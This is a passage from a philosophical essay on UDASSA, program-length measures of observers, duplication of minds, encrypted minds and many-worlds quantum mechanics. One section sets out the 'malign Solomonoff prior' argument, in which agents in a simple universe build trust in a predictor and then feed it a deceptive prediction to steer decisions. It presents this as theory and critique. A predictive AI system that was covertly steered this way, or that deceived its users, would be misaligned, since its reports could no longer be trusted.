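2. The universe is not much bigger than it has to be for human beings to exist.
3. No substantially simpler program produces observers nearly as easily.
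4. Aliens do not vastly outnumber humans.
5. The future will not contain vastly more observers than are alive today.
6. Conscious animals do not vastly outnumber humans. (The archived message breaks off before the end of this item, but the comparison is presumably with humans.)
7. If people learn to miniaturize human minds or speed them up greatly, we should be surprised to find ourselves with such a mind, unless there are enough of them to make up for it.
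8. We will almost never find ourselves in observer-moments of far lower than typical measure, such as those of a million-year-old caveman.

Physics seems to bear out the first prediction, if Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits or fewer is roughly right. The third is riskier. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a rule a few lines long, yet it can carry out any computation. Finney (2005), in *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, conceded that intelligence might evolve in such a world, though its rules are far simpler than ours appear to be. Stephen Wolfram's surveys of simple programs had suggested that between one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand produce stable, interesting structures. Finney concluded that either our universe is much simpler than it looks or these very simple worlds cannot support living beings. Researchers could refute this by finding observers in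 a world like the Game of Life.

The size of the universe looks like evidence against the second prediction. A universe with only one star would not need the 75 bits that Hutter counted for picking out the Sun, so it should have the advantage unless its program is at least 75 bits longer, which nobody has shown.

Astronomers can test Finney's prediction of no visible aliens. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) lists searches for radio broadcasts, laser light, planet-sized artificial structures and alien technology in the Solar System. Finding many civilizations would count against this prediction, though finding none nearby would be little evidence about distant galaxies. Before making the prediction, Finney was puzzled by the absence of visible aliens. In *Peculiarities of our universe* (2004), he asked whether one wouldn't be more likely to live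 in a universe with a vast number of observers.

UDASSA probably does not predict a shortage of aliens. A world w contributes m(w) × m(x | w) to the measure of a human observer-moment x, and neither factor includes the number of aliens in w. If the locator gives coordinates, adding aliens to distant galaxies does not change the human's address. Dai had objected more generally in 1999 that assuming one is a random selection supports no new conclusions once one knows who one is. Finney's prediction about aliens would follow if the shortest locator worked from a numbered list of all observers, because a million times as many observers would then add about 20 bits to the locator. Even then, his prediction about future people would not follow if the list were in order of birth, since later births don't change the numbers of those already on it.

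## What would the shortest program for an observer's experience look like?

Nobody has found the shortest program for an observer-moment. Every calculation that uses addresses and locators depends on Finney's suspicion that the shortest program generates a world and then extracts an observer from it. Carlsmith examines this suspicion by splitting it into two assumptions.

### A world and a locator

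The reference machine has an input tape that holds the program, a work tape for its calculations and an output tape for the result. Carlsmith's work-tape assumption is that when the machine runs the shortest program for someone's observations, it simulates a world on the work tape and then extracts the observations with a locator, which he calls a claw. His input-tape assumption is that one part of the program describes the world and another part describes the locator. The first assumption could be true without the second, but then nobody could hold the world fixed and compare two observers by their locators alone.

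The usual argument for the work-tape assumption is that an observer's data is long, and a program that lists the data is just as long. For comparison, a few lines of code can generate the endlessly detailed Mandelbrot set, so the code and the coordinates of one small region take less space to store than a large picture of that region. Carlsmith finds this argument plausible, but it covers only two ways of producing the data, and there may be many others that nobody has thought of.

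One can also argue from the success of science. The simplest explanation of our experience seems to be that we are observers in an external world, and Solomonoff induction favours simple explanations, so its best programs should contain such a world. Carlsmith is more confident that we live in an external world than that this is the simplest explanation. He also considers arguing, without appealing to simplicity, that we live in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, but he worries that this begs the question. Another difficulty is that Solomonoff proved convergence for predictions. A program could predict every frame of the robot's camera as well as physics does without containing anything that resembles a world.

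Christiano's 2011 posts persuaded some readers of the world-and-locator picture, but he told Carlsmith that he doesn't hold it in any straightforward sense. Someone else in the conversation complained that they had based their entire worldview on misreading a blog post.

Carlsmith has stronger doubts about the input-tape assumption, because a program might save bits by describing the world and the locator together. In his example, the locator reuses part of the world program as a coordinate. Suppose an address in space and time is 330 bits long. The locator for a typical place must contain the whole address. But the first 330 bits of the world program are also the address of some place, and the instruction "use the start of the world program as the address" might take only 30 bits. An observer there would have a locator 300 bits shorter than the neighbours' and therefore about 2^300 times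 their weight. Carlsmith asks whether we should then expect to live there, even though the place is unusual only in that its coordinates match a piece of code in an arbitrary programming language.

A standard theorem limits how much a program can save by such mixing. Let w be a finite world history, w* its shortest program, and x the observer's data. Then, up to a constant,

K(w, x) = K(w) + K(x | w*)

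where K(w, x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both w and x. Any program that produces a world together with an observer's data therefore has a rival in two parts that is longer by at most a constant. The condition is that the second part may read the world's code and not only its history, which is exactly what the coordinate trick requires. So the text does divide at almost no cost, but the length of a locator can depend on the digits of the world program. Carlsmith considers the work-tape assumption the better bet. If it is true, however, the input-tape assumption nearly follows, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether the shortest program simulates a world at all.

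### Starting from the observer's state

The physicist Markus Müller begins without a world. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, describes an observer at one moment by a finite string of bits, the observer state, which includes memories and other information that the observer is not aware of. He then asks what the observer will see next, a question that UDASSA leaves open. He answers it with a version of the universal distribution for strings that keep growing. Let M(x) be the chance that a universal machine, fed with coin flips, produces an output that begins with x. An observer in state x moves next to either x0 or x1, and the chance that the new bit is b is

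P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Müller's probabilities are actual chances, not beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of entering a state of falling, even if it cannot form expectations. Any universal machine can be used, as long as it stays fixed, and the theory's predictions are only those that hold for every choice of machine.

Müller's main theorem addresses whether such an observer would see an orderly world. Let μ be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit, such as quantum mechanics applied to a series of measurements, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's probability of seeing bit b next, P(b | x₁…xₙ), converges to μ(b | x₁…xₙ) as the number of bits n grows.

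The proof combines two facts. First, if μ generates the bits, predictions made with M converge to those of μ on a set of sequences that has probability 1 under μ. Second, M(x) is never less than 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), because the coin flips may begin with the program for μ. A set with probability 1 under μ therefore has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under P.

For a rule of 10 bits, the guaranteed probability is about one in a thousand. If the rule behind our experience takes the 160,000 bits that Hutter guessed for known physics, the guaranteed probability is 2^(−160,000). The theorem guarantees a higher probability for simple laws than for complicated ones, but it does not make a lawful world likely. Müller does not know whether the chances settle on some computable rule with a total probability of 1, but he assumes from that point on that they do. His postulates also describe an observer who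 never dies or forgets, since each state contains all the earlier ones. He calls the postulates "deficient" and treats them as an approximation for observers with a lot of memory.

If the chances do settle on a simple rule μ, the computation that generates μ can serve as an external world. It starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated as it reads random bits, so an observer who calculated backwards would arrive at a simple beginning and might call it the Big Bang. A "locator function" reads the observer's state from the computation. Müller thus derives a world and a locator, which UDASSA's supporters assume. But the theorem yields only a simple rule for the observer's bits, and the shortest program for that rule need not contain planets or tigers that nobody is looking at. To get those, Müller too needs something like the work-tape assumption.

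A second theorem concerns other people. Suppose that Alice finds Bob in her world, and that another locator function reads Bob's state from the same computation. Her world gives Bob one chance of seeing the sun rise tomorrow, and P gives him another, based on his own state. These two chances could be completely different. Müller proves that they converge as Bob's state grows, provided that it gains one bit at a time, forever, and loses nothing. If Bob's state is still short, Alice may watch him see a sunrise that he was unlikely to see according to P. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie".

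Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, widens the theory into a framework with two postulates. The first is that an agent's "self state", an abstract pattern, contains everything there is to say about the agent at a given moment. The second is that the next self state is random, with the probabilities that some universal method of induction would assign. The 2019 theory becomes a preliminary example called the "bit model", and Müller is working on a version in which agents can forget. His motivating case is a dying patient who has paid for a computer simulation of himself and asks whether he will wake up in it. The doctor can list every fact about the hospital and the computer without answering the question.

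The 2024 paper also rejects the question of self-location. It treats the agent as a pattern, so if a universe contains the same self state in many places, the agent is realized in all of them. On this view, the robot that finds two cameras with identical records has no uncertainty about which camera is its own. But the next frame may differ between the cameras, and the bit model still computes the chances for that frame from a sum over programs. If the programs that read the camera in plain view are shorter, they dominate the sum, and the robot will probably see that camera's next frame. Being easy to locate can therefore still give a camera an advantage in predictions of what the robot will see.

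### One program for every world

Tamsin Leake, who writes about AI alignment, keeps the world program but uses the same one for every observer, a program that runs all programs. The locator specifies everything else. Another day, another country, another branch of a quantum experiment and Middle-earth are all places in this single computation, so observations narrow down where the observer is without ever ruling out a world.

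This makes almost no difference for prediction, as Hutter showed for Schmidhuber's program that runs all universes. Leake is drawn to a different measure, based on the time steps of the universal program. An observer would have more weight if the steps that produce it come early or are easy to describe. As evidence, Leake points out that a computer monitor usually shows something coherent, although far more arrangements of its pixels look like noise.

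Leake does not decide between a measure based on early steps and one based on easily described steps. A measure based on easy description would be close to the usual description length of the observer's location. A measure based on early steps would penalize slow computations, whereas description length ignores running time. A world whose physics had to solve extremely hard problems at every moment would then hardly count as real. Our own world would look odd too, because quantum physics seems to allow some calculations that ordinary computers can perform only very slowly.

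Another of Leake's examples concerns what the locator should output. Suppose a stranger says "I'm from", and you wonder whether the next word will be "California" or "Nuuk". A program that prints the sentence with "Nuuk" is probably shorter, but you would expect to hear "California" much more often. Leake proposes weighing programs that produce you hearing the sentence, rather than programs that produce the sentence alone. This supports UDASSA's use of whole observer-moments instead of just the words or pixels an observer perceives.

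### Data from agents in another universe

Even if the shortest program simulates a world and reads data from it, that world might not be ours. Christiano described this possibility in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument at more length. Suppose people use the universal distribution to predict a camera's record and base important decisions on the predictions. The direct program for the record simulates our universe and finds the camera in it. Its locator is long, because a camera is not a natural object in fundamental physics.

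Suppose intelligent agents evolve in a different universe with very simple laws. They discover how simple their physics is and infer that programs for their universe have a lot of weight in the universal distribution. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be most likely to read, such as one particular cell at regular intervals, and take control of that cell. They then simulate other universes, find people who rely on the universal distribution, and write those people's data on the cell. A program that runs the agents' universe and reads the cell then outputs our camera's record. It doesn't need to contain a description of the camera, because the agents find the camera as the program runs, and the computation this takes doesn't add to the program's length. After a long run of correct predictions, the agents could send a false one to get a decision they want.

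Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, the simple grid world that Finney had worried about. Its rules take 6 bytes in a suitable programming language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 square of cells, which takes another 8 bytes, and the instruction for reading a cell might take 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. For comparison, Xu supposes that the observations of someone making an important decision with the universal distribution contain at least a million bytes of information.

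The agents can also ignore most potential targets. If only one universe in a million or a billion uses a reference machine that favours them, concentrating on those universes gains them 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, concentrating on those decisions gains them another 10 bits.

But 16 bytes and a million bytes are not the lengths of two competing programs. The 16 bytes pay for a universe with agents in it, not for agents who send this particular camera's record. Let f be the chance that the agents choose our record for the cell. The lengths to compare are

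Direct: Length(our physics) + Length(camera's locator)

Through agents: Length(their universe) + Length(reading instruction) + log₂(1/f)

If the agents choose evenly among a billion records, the last term is only 30 bits, and the route through agents is far shorter than Hutter's estimate for known physics alone. But the agents also have to choose among universes. If they favour each universe according to the weight of its own program, the length of our physics is part of log₂(1/f) and cancels out of the comparison. The result then depends on whether "data that important decisions depend on" picks out the camera in fewer bits than its locator does. Christiano expects that it does. Critics answer that a program could make the same selection without any agents. Christiano replies that such a program would have to describe the universal distribution in its own code, which probably takes more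 bits than describing a simple universe where agents evolve and work it out. Nobody has written either program, so no one has measured the constants in dispute.

Another objection is that the agents can't see the output tape of the machine that runs them. They don't know which cell the tape records, or whether a live cell counts as a 1 or a 0, since a program that swaps the two is just as short. Christiano's answer is that they can use many cells and many codes at once. A wrong guess produces a string that does not match our data, and Solomonoff induction discards it. The agents' guesses only have to succeed more often than a locator would happen to land on a camera that wasn't designed to be easy to read. That seems plausible, because in the Game of Life a cell that was live at the start is easy to specify, whereas a camera's memory would be a huge, moving pattern of cells.

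Xu also argues that a program that predicts well and later turns deceptive does not need extra code for the change, because the agents inside it decide to deceive. Agents in different universes might want opposite things and cancel each other out, but Xu answers that weight falls so quickly with program length that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. The simulations would need enormous computing power, and Xu treats it as unknown whether the agents would prefer to use that power for something else.

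*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* extends the point about computing power. Because the universal distribution is uncomputable, agents in a computable universe can only simulate people who use an approximation to it. A practical approximation has to favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe until its inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. The people the agents can simulate would therefore give the agents little weight. If the approximation also runs the agents' own universe, the agents have to simulate themselves, and they fall further behind at each level of simulation.

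A commenter replied that one can influence a procedure without running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes the government trust an adviser without building a copy of it. This shows that such influence is possible, but not that agents could predict a stranger's camera record bit by bit. The objection therefore seems strong against any practical method of prediction and less decisive against the ideal distribution. Kosoy's theory addresses a different part of the problem, the bits that the correct hypothesis needs for a bridge rule.

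The agents have a motive to imitate an experience only where someone bases decisions on the universal distribution. They would gain nothing by imitating a medieval farmer's experience, so the argument gives no reason to think that they produce most observer-moments.

### Why are we not quarks?

A person's locator is long for the same reason as a camera's. The equations of physics have terms for particles, fields and positions, but not for observers. A short locator could pick out one quark and print a list of its states. A locator for a person's experience has to identify an observer and decode observations, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of either. Suppose the quark's locator takes 400 bits and the person's takes 10,400. The quark's data then has about 2^10,000 times the weight of the person's. Carlsmith asks why, then, our data isn't the data of a quark.

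Carlsmith finds it unbelievable that a simple locator would output our data by luck, for example by choosing points in space and time at random. Such a locator would almost always print meaningless bits from some random part of the universe, not the continuous sense data of one animal that moves about and keeps exchanging its atoms. To produce our data, the locator has to pick out something like the animal.

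Our existence as observers may show that "observer" can be defined in fewer bits than it seems. Someone already committed to UDASSA should draw that conclusion. But someone still deciding whether to accept the theory should ask what it predicted beforehand, and Carlsmith thinks it predicted that we would find ourselves to be something more like a quark.

Finney's restriction to objects similar to ourselves removes the quarks, but it also brings back a choice of reference class, so UDASSA loses part of the advantage Dai saw in it. Carlsmith grants that SIA and SSA also assume that one is an observer, so he isn't sure the puzzle counts against UDASSA in particular. Müller grants that most observer states have nothing to do with humans or animals, but he doesn't face the puzzle in this form because his formula gives only the probability of the next state given the present one.

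Someone who uses the universal distribution only to predict can also ignore the puzzle. A predictor starts from the data it has, and programs that print the history of a quark fail to match that data from the beginning. The puzzle is a problem for people who want measure to explain who they are. If a larger measure is the reason that Finney was not a bug-eyed alien, as Dai suggested, then the same reasoning implies that Finney should have been a quark.

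## Do copies and thicker computers count for more?

Comparing two computers that run the same mind avoids the puzzle about quarks, because both locators have to recognize the same kind of thing. Christiano used such a comparison in 2011 to argue for UDASSA. In his example, a computer two atoms thick simulates a person. Someone cuts it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation. Either the thick computer counted for as much as the two thin ones together, or it didn't.

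If a thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones it can be cut into, a simulation can count for more on one machine than on another, though the person inside notices no difference. If it doesn't, the cut itself has moral significance, and we have to say when the change happens. Perhaps each layer could already run alone before the cut, in which case physical contact would have to matter. Or suppose two thin computers compare their states from time to time and destroy themselves if they ever disagree. Do these checks turn two people into one? Christiano found such questions more troubling than the idea that some computers count for more.

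### When does one mind become two?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Worse, if the universe is infinite and random processes produce every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain, because every painful experience would already exist.

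Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. The temperature of the cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 kelvin, so in an infinite universe nearly everyone who measures it sees that figure, and only a few people with faulty instruments see 3.1. If identical experiences count only once, the two readings are about equally common, and seeing 2.7 is no longer a reason to believe that the temperature is 2.7. Bostrom therefore accepts Duplication.

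To find the moment at which a second mind appears, he imagines a computer built of copper wires. He draws an imaginary plane along the middle of each wire and every other component, inserts a thin insulating sheet along each plane, and then moves the two halves far apart. The imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving halves that already work independently seems to change nothing either, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. The insulation stops current from flowing through the lower half to get around a blockage in the upper half, so each half now responds only to its own inputs.

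*Weighting the probability of being a mind*, a post by yttrium, uses a similar cut to pose a problem about probability. One computer simulates a mind about to see a red light, and another simulates a mind about to see a green one. Someone who knows they are one of these minds would give red a probability of 1/2. If the red computer is sliced lengthwise before it is switched on, the voltages stay the same and the currents halve, but there are now two red computers, so the probability should be 2/3. Yttrium could find no natural rule for how far apart the halves must be to count as two, and proposed weighting each mind by the amount of matter that computes it, which keeps the probability at 1/2. If Bostrom is right, the distance is irrelevant, and the probability rises when the insulation is added.

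Insulation can be imperfect, however, and Bostrom considers a sheet that lets each signal through with some probability P. As P falls from 1 to 0, one computer becomes two, but there is no obvious value of P at which the second mind appears. He concludes that the number of minds can be a fraction, such as 0.85 or 1.78. The experience feels the same throughout, and only its quantity changes, as it does when two people rather than one have a headache.

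So if the computer simulates someone in pain, Bostrom thinks a perfectly insulating sheet doubles the amount of pain, while Christiano thinks the total stays the same.

### Three ways to locate the same computer

Christiano's reason is that any short description of a thin computer has two counterparts for the thick one, one pointing to each layer. Suppose it takes 41 bits to point to a layer. Each description then has a weight of 2^(−41), and the two together have a weight of 2^(−40), before and after the cut. A commenter on yttrium's post put it the other way round, saying that pointing to either half takes one bit more than pointing to the whole.

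This argument works if the locator is a plain coordinate. Suppose the world has V places, the mind fills n of them, and a fixed routine can read the mind starting from any of the n. A random address then finds the mind with probability n/V. If V is 2^50 and the thin computer's one layer fills 512 places, its weight is 2^9/2^50 = 2^(−41). The thick computer fills 1,024 places, so its weight is twice that.

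The same rule applies to time. If engineers shrink a mind to a thousandth of its volume and run it a thousand times faster, each observer-moment fills about a millionth as much spacetime. Finney therefore predicted that we should be surprised to find ourselves with such a mind. He tentatively accepted that moving into a small, fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying.

But n/V leaves out the length of the reading routine. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks about a brain that everyone on Earth simulates by hand, each person playing one neuron and passing slips of paper to the others. If one second of thought takes them three years, the slowness alone shortens the address by about 27 bits. However, the routine has to find and interpret billions of slips of paper, which could easily add far more than 27 bits to its length.

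A locator could instead count instances and output "the kth computer that runs this mind", but it then has to include k. One standard prefix-free code uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits each for 2 and 3, and 5 bits each for 4 to 7. The first computer gets a weight of 1/2 and the second gets 1/8, so a second copy adds a quarter as much as the first. Seven copies have a total weight of 7/8, and infinitely many have a total weight of 1.

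This only works if the locator can specify "this mind" briefly. A locator that contained a complete record of the mind would be no shorter than a program that prints the record. A shorter phrase, such as "a computer that simulates a human being", also matches other people's computers. Our two copies might then be numbers 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 on the list of matches. Each number takes 39 bits, so the second copy doubles the weight after all.

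Counting also requires a rule for what makes something one instance. Pruss (2004) argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that functionalism, the view that a mind is a particular kind of functional system, gives the wrong number of minds. He argues that if someone makes a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person, standard functionalism implies that there are three people, or perhaps only one, instead of two. The thick computer raises a similar difficulty, since one could count the top layer, the bottom layer and the whole as separate instances.

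A locator might also find the computer at an early stage and follow it from there. Suppose technicians will toss a coin and strip off one of the computer's two layers if it lands heads. Under plain coordinates, the simulated person should expect tails with probability 2/3, because heads halves the weight. But a locator that used 40 bits to find the computer while it was thick can keep following it after it becomes thin with hardly any new instructions, so the weight stays near 2^(−40). If the computer splits into two working halves, the locator needs one more bit to specify which half to follow. Each half then has a weight of 2^(−41), and the total is still 2^(−40). After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 computers with a weight of 2^(−50) each.

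In *UDASSA*, Rice similarly suggests that a program could save bits by finding one moment of a person's life and then following the person. But a computer's weight would then depend on its history. A computer that was always thin takes 41 bits to find, while one that used to be thick takes 40 and so has twice the weight, even if the two are now exactly alike.

The table gives the total weight after each change, with the weight of the original thick computer set to 1. These values hold if the counting locator treats a thick computer as one instance and lists only copies of this mind, and if any new computer is as easy to find as the original.

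| Change | Coordinate | Counting | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip off one layer | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut into two working halves | 1 | 1 1/4 | 1 |
| Build a second thick computer | 2 | 1 1/4 | 2 |

The universal distribution includes all these locators, and the shortest ones dominate the sum. Stripping off a layer lowers the total weight by only about 0.05 percent if the following locator is 10 bits shorter than the coordinate one, but by nearly half if it is 10 bits longer. Nobody knows the lengths, so UDASSA alone does not imply that thicker computers count for more.

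The choice also matters for ordinary copying. Dai imagined someone who is copied once, and whose copy is then copied. Locating the three people by coordinates gives them equal weights, while a locator that follows each split gives the original 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Dai's own point was that the person can't use either set of weights to work out what to expect next.

### Would you move to a thinner computer?

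Dai also asked Christiano to imagine learning that he lived in a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. The operator offers him a choice between moving to a computer one atom thick and tossing a coin that may end the simulation. If thickness counts, the move halves his measure for certain, and the coin toss halves it on average. Dai asked whether Christiano would really be indifferent between the two options.

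Few people would be. A defender of UDASSA can answer that the shortest locator may follow the person from one computer to the other, so that the move barely reduces the person's measure. Dai suggested instead reading measure as how much we care, so that we needn't care exactly half as much about a person on a thinner machine. This fits the intuition better, but then the length of the locator no longer determines how much we should care about someone.

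A commenter on yttrium's post gave an example in which assigning more probability to heavier computers leads to a worse choice. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible runs on either a 1 kg or a 2 kg computer, depending on a coin toss, and doesn't know which. Option A produces 5 paperclips if the computer weighs 1 kg, and option B produces 4 if it weighs 2 kg. On average, A yields 2.5 paperclips and B yields 2. But an AI that gives the heavier computer twice the probability expects 1.67 from A and 2.67 from B, so it chooses B and gets fewer paperclips on average. In reply, yttrium distinguished the paperclips that exist from the paperclips that the AI experiences. The distinction is fair, but it implies that an agent with goals in the outside world shouldn't use thickness as a probability.

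Carlsmith asks why atoms should be the unit. The shortest locator might select from computers or causal structures rather than arrangements of atoms, in which case thick and thin computers would have equal weight. If the locator had to list every particle, the thick computer would be harder to describe than the thin one. One reply is that positions belong to the language of physics, and that larger computers have shorter addresses in a universe tiled with computers. The quark puzzle weakens this reply, because a locator that can identify minds or computers may also be able to count them.

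Carlsmith is also unconvinced by Christiano's reason for wanting the total to stay constant. He takes the worry to be that something morally important would have vague boundaries, which philosophers already accept in many other cases. Bostrom's fractional minds would also make the transition gradual, without relying on program length.

Nate Soares, who introduced the box of ten prizes, gives "decent odds" to the view that thickening a computer or adding exact copies makes no difference. An agent in Kosoy's theory likewise considers which computations run, not how often they run. To Soares, more copies seem to mean that more is happening, but a second identical simulation of a friend doesn't seem to make the world better, except as a backup. His main complaint is that UDASSA agrees with one of these intuitions without showing what is wrong with the other.

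One reply is that quantum mechanics already seems to allow some things to happen to a greater degree than others, and Soares admits he shares this intuition. Bostrom's argument about an infinite universe seems harder to answer. If every experience already exists somewhere and further copies add nothing, it is unclear how any action could make experiences better or worse. Someone can still reject Unification and prefer ten different people to ten copies of one person, because variety may be valuable in itself.

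### Backups, broadcasts and lookup tables

Engineers sometimes build each component in triplicate and take a majority vote, so that one faulty part does no harm. Bostrom discusses a simpler case, a circuit in which every gate has a twin and the two outputs join before the next gate. He sees only one mind here, because a single gate does far too little to support an experience and the twins never run independently for longer than one step. In his view, if they ran independently for longer, fragments of a second experience would appear, and eventually a complete one. If observers are instead located by coordinates, a computer with three of each component could have three times the weight even if the copies rejoin after every step.

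Reliability also matters more in Bostrom's view than under UDASSA. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99 percent of the time, but in one run all 1,000 operations happen to come out right. The chance of this is about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom thinks such a run may produce only a fraction of a mind, because the parts had only a weak tendency to give the right output. Under UDASSA, a world program needs about 14.5 extra bits to specify the lucky outcomes. Once the world is given, though, a locator can read the states as easily as on a reliable machine.

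The two approaches to matter also differ over recordings. Another commenter asked yttrium about a computer that broadcasts its state to a billion television screens at every step. Yttrium answered that the screens don't count because they do no computing. But a UDASSA locator can read the state from any screen, so under the coordinate approach the broadcast could increase the weight by a factor of about a billion (30 bits).

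A machine can also replace computation with storage. Aaronson asks whether a brain would still be conscious if a gigantic lookup table simulated it. Suppose the table gives the brain's state for each of the 2^1,000 possible inputs of 1,000 bits. Every row exists even if the machine never reads it, and picking one out by its address takes about 1,000 bits. A locator that instead finds the row the machine is currently reading may need far fewer. In *UDASSA*, Rice sees no reason to disqualify such a table, but suspects that its size makes the address longer. If the table contained only the person's replies and not the brain states behind them, the locator would have to reconstruct those states itself, so the table would save few bits.

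### A mind under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first made possible, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Anyone without the key sees only one random-looking string turning into another. Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain this way and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. The question is whether the computation still produces your consciousness.

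*homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* considers the easier case in which the key is nearby. The encryption then hides nothing in practice and works like a virtual machine, an extra layer of software between the program and the hardware. People who think a digital computer can be conscious therefore have little reason to make an exception for one running an encrypted program.

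Under UDASSA, how much an encrypted mind counts depends on where the key is. The locator has to find both the computer's state and the key, then decrypt the state. Rice calculates that this multiplies the mind's measure by (1/2)^L, where L is the length of the program that finds the key. If the key is in the next room, L might be 20 bits. If it is in another galaxy, L might be 330 bits, the length of a full address in space and time, and the measure would be 2^310 times smaller than with the key in the next room.

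If someone destroys the key, the locator can still read it from an earlier moment in the world's history. Rice sees this as the difference between an encrypted mind and one extracted from a brick wall, since no short key to the wall ever existed.

The locator could also contain the key instead of looking for it, which would take 256 bits if the key came from a random seed of that length. Or it could compute the key. A commenter on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted computations* pointed out that the machine running the computation must have the circuit and the public key. In a public-key system, a program could recover a working secret key by trying every possibility until one fits the public key. The search would take longer than the age of the universe, but description length doesn't include running time. If the instructions for the search take 120 bits, getting a key that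 is in another galaxy takes 120 bits instead of 330, and destroying the key adds nothing. Even so, moving the key there from the next room would add 100 bits and divide the person's measure by about 10^30, even though nobody touched the computer.

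## Are observers too costly to find in very large or branching universes?

Hiding a key in another galaxy lengthens one person's locator, but if the universe branches, as one reading of quantum mechanics holds, everyone's locator keeps getting longer. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, which gives a number called an amplitude to each state the system could be in. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, one Universe contains many worlds, each with a single past but many futures.

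Finney listed this among the main problems for UDASSA in 2005, and credited Dai with noticing it first. A many-worlds universe has a short program, but it splits at every quantum event. An observer's measure depends on the fraction of the universe's resources that goes into that observer, and the splitting makes this fraction almost zero. Finney concluded that such a universe contributes essentially nothing to anyone's measure.

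He overstated the difference when he wrote that finding an observer takes exponentially more information in a branching universe. After n two-way splits there are 2^n branches, but specifying one takes only n bits. That is still an immense amount of information, because n counts the quantum events in the history of the universe.

### Ten measurements

Suppose a physicist measures the spins of ten electrons, each equally likely to be up or down. In a many-worlds universe, the locator needs 10 bits to name one of the 1,024 branches. If the wave function instead collapses at each measurement, leaving one truly random result, the locator has only one history to search, but the world program needs 10 bits to state the results. The totals are equal, so the objection applies equally to both kinds of world.

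Only a world whose randomness is fake does better. A pseudo-random generator is a short program that stretches a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If the generator and its seed take 200 bits, the extra cost of the outcomes in each kind of world is:

| World | Where the bits go | After 10 measurements | After 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Locator | 10 | 1,000 |
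| Truly random collapse | World program | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pseudo-random collapse | World program | 200 | 200 |

A commenter on Soares's *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* objected that Solomonoff induction can't use a many-worlds theory, because induction needs one definite series of observations and the theory yields every series. Soares replied that the weight spreads over a class of programs, each of which describes quantum mechanics and then lists the outcomes for one branch. These are the programs in the first row of the table.

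Ten bits is also more than it takes to locate some observers. Suppose the physicist's assistant has read only three of the results, and the other seven have had no effect on her brain. Then 128 branches contain the same observer-moment. Each has a weight of 1/1,024, so their total weight is 1/8, the same as for a 3-bit address. Only outcomes that leave a trace in the observer reduce her measure, and most quantum events in distant stars leave none.

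This lends some support to the idea that most branches somehow contain the same people, a solution Finney thought might seem absurd. The idea is hard to believe for the whole of history, since chance helped decide who was born. But an observer's measure need not fall every time an atom decays somewhere.

### Randomness from a short program

Finney was more attracted to the possibility that the wave function really collapses and a pseudo-random generator determines the results. He conceded that truly random collapse would not help, and he knew of no account of collapse that he found coherent. He was also uneasy that, under this solution, every chance event in human history, down to which sperm reached which egg, would have followed from a short seed that existed before the Big Bang.

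Schmidhuber had made a similar prediction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He proposed a "speed prior", which gives less weight to a universe the more time and memory it takes to compute. If our universe comes from this distribution, everything that looks random in it must come from a program that is both short and fast. The times at which neutrons decay should follow a hidden pattern, perhaps one that links neutrons far apart. Measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated at a distance, should also follow a hidden pattern. He suggested that nobody had found such a pattern because nobody had looked systematically.

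Inspecting the data may not reveal a pattern, because the output of a short program can look as random as the digits of π. Schmidhuber points out that gaps in the data make the pattern even harder to find. The numbers from 1 to 100 follow an obvious pattern, but it is hard to see from only 7, 19, 54 and 57. Researchers could run every candidate program in turn, but they have no upper limit on how long the search would take, so a failed search never refutes the prediction.

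A locator in a branching universe can contain the same 200-bit generator and use its output as the address of a branch. Finding an observer whose results follow the generator then takes no more bits among many branches than in a single world. The bit count therefore doesn't support Finney's remark that a theory of many universes might, ironically, disprove many worlds.

UDASSA also gives little reason to expect that our own results come from a pseudo-random generator. After 1,000 measurements, the history that the generator produces has a weight of 2^(−200), far more than the 2^(−1,000) of any other single history. But there are 2^1,000 histories, so the ordinary ones have a total weight of nearly 1. A reply in the discussion of Christiano's 2011 post makes the general point that random processes have about as much total weight as deterministic ones. Finney was comparing how much different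 worlds contribute to the measure of one observer. The pseudo-random world contributes more only if that observer's results match the generator's output; otherwise it contributes nothing.

### Why squared amplitudes?

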